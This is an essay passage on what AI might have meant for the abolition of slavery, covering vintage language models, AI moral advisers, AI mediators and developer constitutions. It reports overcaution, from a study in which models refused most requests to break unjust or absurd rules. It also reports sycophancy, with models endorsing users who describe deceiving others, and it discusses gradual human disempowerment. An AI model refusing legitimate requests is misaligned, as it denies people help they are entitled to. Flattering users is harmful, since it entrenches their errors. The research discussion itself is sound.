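It would be more useful to know what an AI would have said about slavery before abolition, but that is hard to test. The training text of a model that stops in 1930 includes the whole abolition movement, so if the model condemned slavery, it might only be repeating the view that prevailed. The test needs a model trained only on text from before 1787. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected English texts from as far back as 1700, but most of them date from the nineteenth century. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made a model for the eighteenth century, but they did so by further training Llama 3, a modern model whose original training text already covered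 abolition.

An AI trained in 1780 on every book in English would have read Locke and Montesquieu, law reports, travelers' accounts and manuals for merchants, but very little by anyone who had been a slave, apart from Phillis Wheatley's poems and a few short narratives. It might have made Heyrick's argument about the pest house forty-four years before she did, since the argument required no new facts. But Cugoano, Equiano and Prince had not yet published, Haiti did not exist, and nobody knew how Antigua would fare without apprenticeship. On Anderson's account, this evidence came from people's actions, and the AI could not have produced it by reasoning about the books of 1780.

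An AI's own refusals can't take the place of that evidence, because a model refuses what its training has led it to refuse, whereas a fugitive took an enormous risk to show what he would not accept. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI to help write 1,290 requests from imaginary people who wanted to break a rule. The rule was fair in some cases, but in most it was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had an exception that plainly applied. They sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.4. The models refused to help with 75.4 percent of the requests to break a rule that did not deserve obedience. In 57.5 percent of these cases they engaged with the reason for disobeying, so many of the refusals did not come from failing to notice that reason.

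Much of what Anderson calls contention is rule-breaking. Anyone who hid a fugitive slave in Ohio in 1851 was committing a federal crime, and a model with these habits might have expressed sympathy and declined to help. The study doesn't show whether it would still have helped draft a petition, though it might have, because Pattison and colleagues left out requests for lawful challenges such as complaints.

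The experiment also had to use rules that really were bad, so it included only cases in which a politically moderate, impartial observer would see the injustice immediately. This filter is sensible for an experiment, but in 1780 it would have excluded slavery.

### An adviser that starts from your own principles

An AI could help people think through moral questions and leave the verdict to them. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software modelled on Firth's ideal observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but unlike Firth's observer it would take account of the user's principles and values. They argue that it would enhance people's moral autonomy.

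An adviser that checked people's views for consistency would have helped Condorcet much more than Ross. It could have asked Condorcet how his timetable fitted his principles, and pointed out the remedies he had overlooked. Ross believed that God had placed servants under their masters, and an adviser working from that principle would have told him how to be a conscientious slaveholder. Reflective equilibrium has long had this weakness, because it can make someone's beliefs consistent without correcting the principles they start from, and speeding up the process doesn't change that.

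An AI adviser might have done better with Ross's factual claims. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. This is encouraging because the proslavery case consisted largely of factual claims. But hardly any of the participants stood to lose a fortune by changing their minds, and the AI had reliable facts to give them, whereas much of what an American could read about Jamaica in 1857 came from planters and their friends.

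People also choose their advisers, and an AI can become one of Adam Smith's indulgent spectators. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. A model like that could have reassured a planter that he was right to own slaves.

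Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o fifty dilemmas from The Ethicist, the advice column Appiah writes in *The New York Times*, and asked Americans to rate its answers and the column's. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful.

On Appiah's theory of moral revolutions, though, people already had good advice before they changed. Gentlemen gave up dueling when it no longer earned the respect of other gentlemen, and an AI is not a member of any such group. Outsiders can sometimes shame people, as foreigners shamed Kang Youwei over footbinding, but Kang wanted those foreigners to respect China. People may come to want the respect of AI systems too, but it is hard to see why they should while a company can change a system's opinion by retraining it.

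Tam's we-reasoning creates a similar difficulty for an AI, because it is open only to members of the group. An AI could have written Granville Sharp a good paragraph about Britain's national sin, but Sharp would have had to put his own name to it, because he belonged to the nation and the AI did not.

### A mediator

Kitcher's theory offers the most obvious role for an AI, because he wants conversations among everyone affected, and these are slow and expensive to hold. Justice Everywhere reports that he thinks technology can help with them.

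Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a mediator that they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in this way:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. One language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election among these predicted rankings picks a winner.
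4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the first model revises it.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's about 56 percent of the time, though the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Members of the AI-mediated groups moved closer to one another's views, which did not happen in groups that only exchanged opinions.

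A statement that everyone can accept may not be what a moral dispute needs. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted people to arrange a discussion so that it ends in consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines the "common ground" that the Habermas Machine is designed to find as propositions that people accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. It can include a clear account of what they still disagree about, which they can then settle by a vote or a negotiation. This aim is modest but useful, and it is closer to compliance than to the change of heart that Kitcher hopes for. His participants have to open themselves to other people's feelings, whereas users of the Habermas Machine can finish without meeting. Julia Hermann, who interviewed Kitcher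 for Justice Everywhere, wonders whether people can sympathise with one another as well in virtual conversations as face to face.

In 1833 ministers, abolitionists and the West India lobby negotiated the terms of abolition. A mediator looking for a statement that all three could accept would probably have proposed something like compensation for the owners and a few years of apprenticeship, which is what Parliament passed. The result would have been different if the machine had included enslaved people too, because they greatly outnumbered the owners and its simulated election gives every participant an equal vote. But somebody has to decide who takes part before the machine can start, and the struggle over slavery was mostly about who got to take part.

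Distance and lack of time also keep people out of conversations. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants in AI-mediated discussions still have to read, write and come back as the debate goes on, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Such a representative could have helped an enslaved woman cutting cane in Jamaica, but it would have had to learn from her what she wanted, at a time when an overseer could flog her for complaining. If its makers had relied on estate records and planters' letters instead, it might have told Parliament that she was contented. A simulated public is still a risky substitute for a real one. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) cites findings that populations simulated by language models underrepresent minority opinions.

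Such representatives seem better suited to those who can't speak at all. An AI could speak for future people, as one member of each group did in Kamijo's experiment, and it would have no use for the money. But it could not find out afterwards whether it had represented them correctly.

### Carrying testimony

Mary Prince depended on white allies to write down and publish her story. Today a migrant worker with a phone can dictate an account of her employer in her own language, and an AI can transcribe it, translate it and suggest where to send it. In Anderson's terms, this makes it easier to make a claim and gives allies less control over what the witness says. The AI may still smooth her account into its usual prose, much as an editor would.

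Models of the past seem to let people talk with the dead. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested how such a conversation affects people's views of moral change. Most people think earlier generations were more moral than their own, although decades of surveys show little change in how people rate the morality of those around them. Yakura and colleagues assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants also guessed the model's judgments of four situations, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her.

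Before the conversation, both groups said that people a hundred years ago cared more about being kind, honest and good than people do now. After it, the talkie group's rating of those earlier people fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, and its belief in moral decline disappeared. The other group's rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group significantly changed its opinion of people today. The second rating came immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts, and none of the situations concerned slavery.

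The participants lowered their opinion of "people about 100 years ago", which may have corrected one error but introduced another, because talkie represents only some of those people. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested the model, asked 100 copies of it what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860 (Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*). One reply named Mr. Buchanan as president and Mr. Lincoln as his expected successor. When Breen asked for their professions, the answers included physician, journalist and gentleman, and the personas were overwhelmingly male. None of Breen's examples is a slave, though around four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860.

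This follows from what people printed and what libraries kept. Luo and colleagues report that Harvard's library books make up 97.7 percent of their 54-billion-token collection. Parliamentary debates supply 0.36 percent, trials at the Old Bailey in London 0.07 percent, and a separate collection of pamphlets less than 0.01 percent. Some of Harvard's books are surely by former slaves, but a model that learns by prediction will give most weight to what appears most often in its training data. Modern influence also gets into these models. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War, and they used Claude to grade its answers while training it to hold a conversation.

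Res Obscura sensibly concludes that these models can't replace historical sources and have no access to anyone's inner life. Breen would use them to explore the assumptions of a period. Polay and colleagues are harsher. They see talkie as undoing the work of historians who have reconstructed enslaved people's lives from colonial ledgers. Those historians treat a gap in the record as evidence of who had the power to keep records, while a chatbot fills the gap with fluent prose. Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan, similarly fears that chatbots will drown out real voices from the past. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes teaching with the wartime diary of a sixteen-year-old girl. Her family printed it privately in 2019, and it is not available online, so a model's web training data probably doesn't include it.

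### Checking testimony

Mary Prince's allies also had to vouch for her scars. An AI could check a witness's account against shipping records, newspapers and court files in a few minutes, and its credibility would not depend on its sex or social rank. But its answers have to be accurate. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. ChatGPT named the wrong author, then directed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which she looked up and confirmed. In a later session it told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book, and in a third it sent her to a neo-Nazi edition it described as a scholarly resource. She caught every mistake because she already knew the subject. A student project at Northeastern University's NULab found that ChatGPT's accounts of slavery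 in New England also differed widely from recent scholarship.

An AI that denies a true report with complete confidence would seriously endanger a witness whom nobody wants to believe. Colonel Lloyd's slaves told visitors they were contented, so an AI that checked claims by counting statements would have found overwhelming support for the colonel.

AI is more promising as a historian's assistant. Waddington has used it to build archival databases in days instead of months, and some unsettled questions about abolition need this kind of work. An AI could search thousands of antislavery petitions for appeals to national honor, to test Tam's claim about patriotic motives, or sort slaveholders' private letters to help decide between Anderson and Pleasants. Historians would need to check a sample of the AI's decisions by hand, but they would not need to trust its moral judgment.

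AI also makes testimony easier to fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Faking them took only ordinary software. Anderson treats hundreds of thousands of objectors as strong evidence against a rule. Petitions did provide such evidence in 1833, because somebody had to carry each sheet from door to door. Officials who suspect that a machine wrote the letters have an excuse to ignore all of them, including the real ones. Protests that require people to show up in person or lose a day's wages would remain good evidence for longer.

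### Does AI hold old values in place?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that AI's dependence on the past makes it a poor guide to moral change. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares today's systems to mirrors that reflect the most common patterns in the records people have left. Someone who relies on these systems for guidance carries those patterns into the future, just when people may need to break with them. Vallor also worries that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose practice in making them.

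The models trained on old texts support Vallor, since they reproduce the prejudices of their period. One reply is that the historical record also includes dissenters such as Cugoano, whose book is in libraries, and a user can ask a model to argue as he did. Abolitionists themselves relied largely on inherited sources and ideas, such as the Bible and British liberty, to oppose slavery. This rebuts the claim that a system trained on the past can only repeat its dominant opinions, but it doesn't resolve Vallor's worry about what happens by default, because users have to know that another view exists before they can ask for it.

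Developers can also change the values a model reflects by training it further to discourage bigoted answers. Polay and colleagues report that talkie's makers declined to do so because they saw it as putting a thumb on the scale. Most commercial developers do train their models this way, so the models reflect the values of a few present-day companies as well as those of the past. Whether that is an improvement depends on the companies, and most of the people affected have no say in their decisions.

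ProgressGym is an attempt to train AI on moral change. Qiu and colleagues compiled 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first and made two models for each century. They measured a model's values with 5,104 questions grouped into 19 dimensions, such as the relative weight of different moral rules. In one test, an AI receives the values of successive centuries and scores higher the closer it comes to those of later centuries.

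The test counts whatever came later as progress. Alexander Stephens made the same assumption in 1861, when he expected the educated world to accept his doctrine. An AI trained this way on texts from 1500 to 1750 would have forecast more slavery. The source material is also a limitation, because about two thirds of the text is legal, judging by the document counts and average lengths that Qiu and colleagues give. Laws record what a legislature finally decided, but often leave out the revolt or boycott that pushed it to act.

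*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) examines the opposite danger. Models learn what people believe, repeat it to millions of users, and then learn from what those users write. In a mathematical model and in simulations, this loop could leave a whole population confident of something false, provided that people trusted the AI too much. Opinions became less varied before the false belief set in. The researchers then looked for the same early sign in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that the variety of concepts fell around the release of new versions of the model. They say that this partially supports the hypothesis. That seems fair, since a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that users came to believe something false, and people may have changed what they used ChatGPT for.

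An AI could affect moral change most through its effect on small minorities. In 1770 opposition to the slave trade was mostly the concern of a few Quakers and eccentrics. If every Briton had consulted the same adviser, and it had summarised the prevailing view, the London committee might have had fewer half-convinced readers in 1787. But an adviser that summarised Benezet fairly for anyone who asked might have found him readers years earlier.

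### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Developers have had to decide what a model should do if it concludes that most people are wrong about a moral question. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude may reach novel and controversial conclusions when it inquires into ethics, but it should keep a very strong default toward acting in "conventional, expected ways". If its reasoning seriously conflicts with basic values that most people share, it should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. Claude can refuse to take part in something it finds unethical. If it sees further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too.

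OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its own models, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation, and it means that a model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. The model should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the best sign of what they value.

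This caution is reasonable because Stephens was as sure of his moral discovery as any abolitionist, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from the inside whether an AI is reasoning like him or like them. An AI's mistakes would also spread further than a pamphleteer's, because one model talks to millions of people.

An AI that followed these documents in 1780 would have been a very mild abolitionist. Anthropic's list of widely shared values includes opposition to exploitation and abuse, so the AI could have told a Liverpool slave trader that his trade violated values he already held. It could also have refused to plan his next voyage. Beyond that, it would have had to persuade him, and Anderson thinks argument is what people with unaccountable power can most easily ignore. It might have had more success with the people of Manchester, who owned no slaves and were willing to listen. In effect,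 the developers have given AI the role that moral argument played in British abolition and left the disruption to people.

### When nobody needs your work

AI may also affect how much disruption human beings can cause. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), among them David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, set out the danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

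1. Economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human labor and thought, this dependence weakens.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them, even if nobody wishes them harm.
4. People will find this hard to reverse, because they will have less influence over the very institutions they would need to change.

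They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need fewer taxpayers and tend to give citizens less say.

Much of the contention by enslaved and freed people in the history of abolition depended on others needing their work. In 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans could shake the British government by stopping work because nobody else would cut the cane. After 1838, they could turn down a planter's wages for the same reason. The Union enlisted black men when it was short of soldiers, and their service then became an argument for their rights. If the planters had owned machines that harvested sugar, a strike would not have inconvenienced anyone.

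Planters with such machines would also have had less reason to enslave people. This is the best objection to applying Kulveit and colleagues' argument to slavery, and automation may well remove the motive for forced labor. But it does not remove the motive for taking what people have or for neglecting them. In the 1830s Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land and had little use for their work. The Cherokees published a newspaper, won a case in the Supreme Court, and sent Congress a petition with more than fifteen thousand names. White sympathisers petitioned for them too. The army still drove them west in 1838, and perhaps four thousand died.

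After automation, people could still argue, testify, sue and petition. They could also vote, which neither the Cherokees nor the slaves could do. As long as people keep the vote, they can tax the owners of AI and regulate what they do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that wealth and influence would flow to institutions that don't need voters, and that these institutions would shape the law in their own favor. We can only guess how far this would go, since no society has yet tried to run on so little human labor. But people who had lost both their economic leverage and their political power would be in roughly the position of farmed animals, whose sincere advocates have had very mixed results over two centuries.

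Anthropic's constitution acknowledges part of this problem when it notes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make those others unnecessary. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to take part. An AI that did so would provide a kind of resistance that the oppressed no longer could. But the models that Pattison and colleagues tested often refused to help people get around an unjust rule, and the experiment did not test whether they would refuse to enforce one.

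In June 1854 Joseph Hayes, a captain in the Boston police, resigned rather than help send Anthony Burns back to slavery. His colleagues obeyed their orders, and Burns was returned to Virginia. If copies of a single AI model had made up the whole force, they would probably all have obeyed or all have refused, depending largely on the company that trained them.
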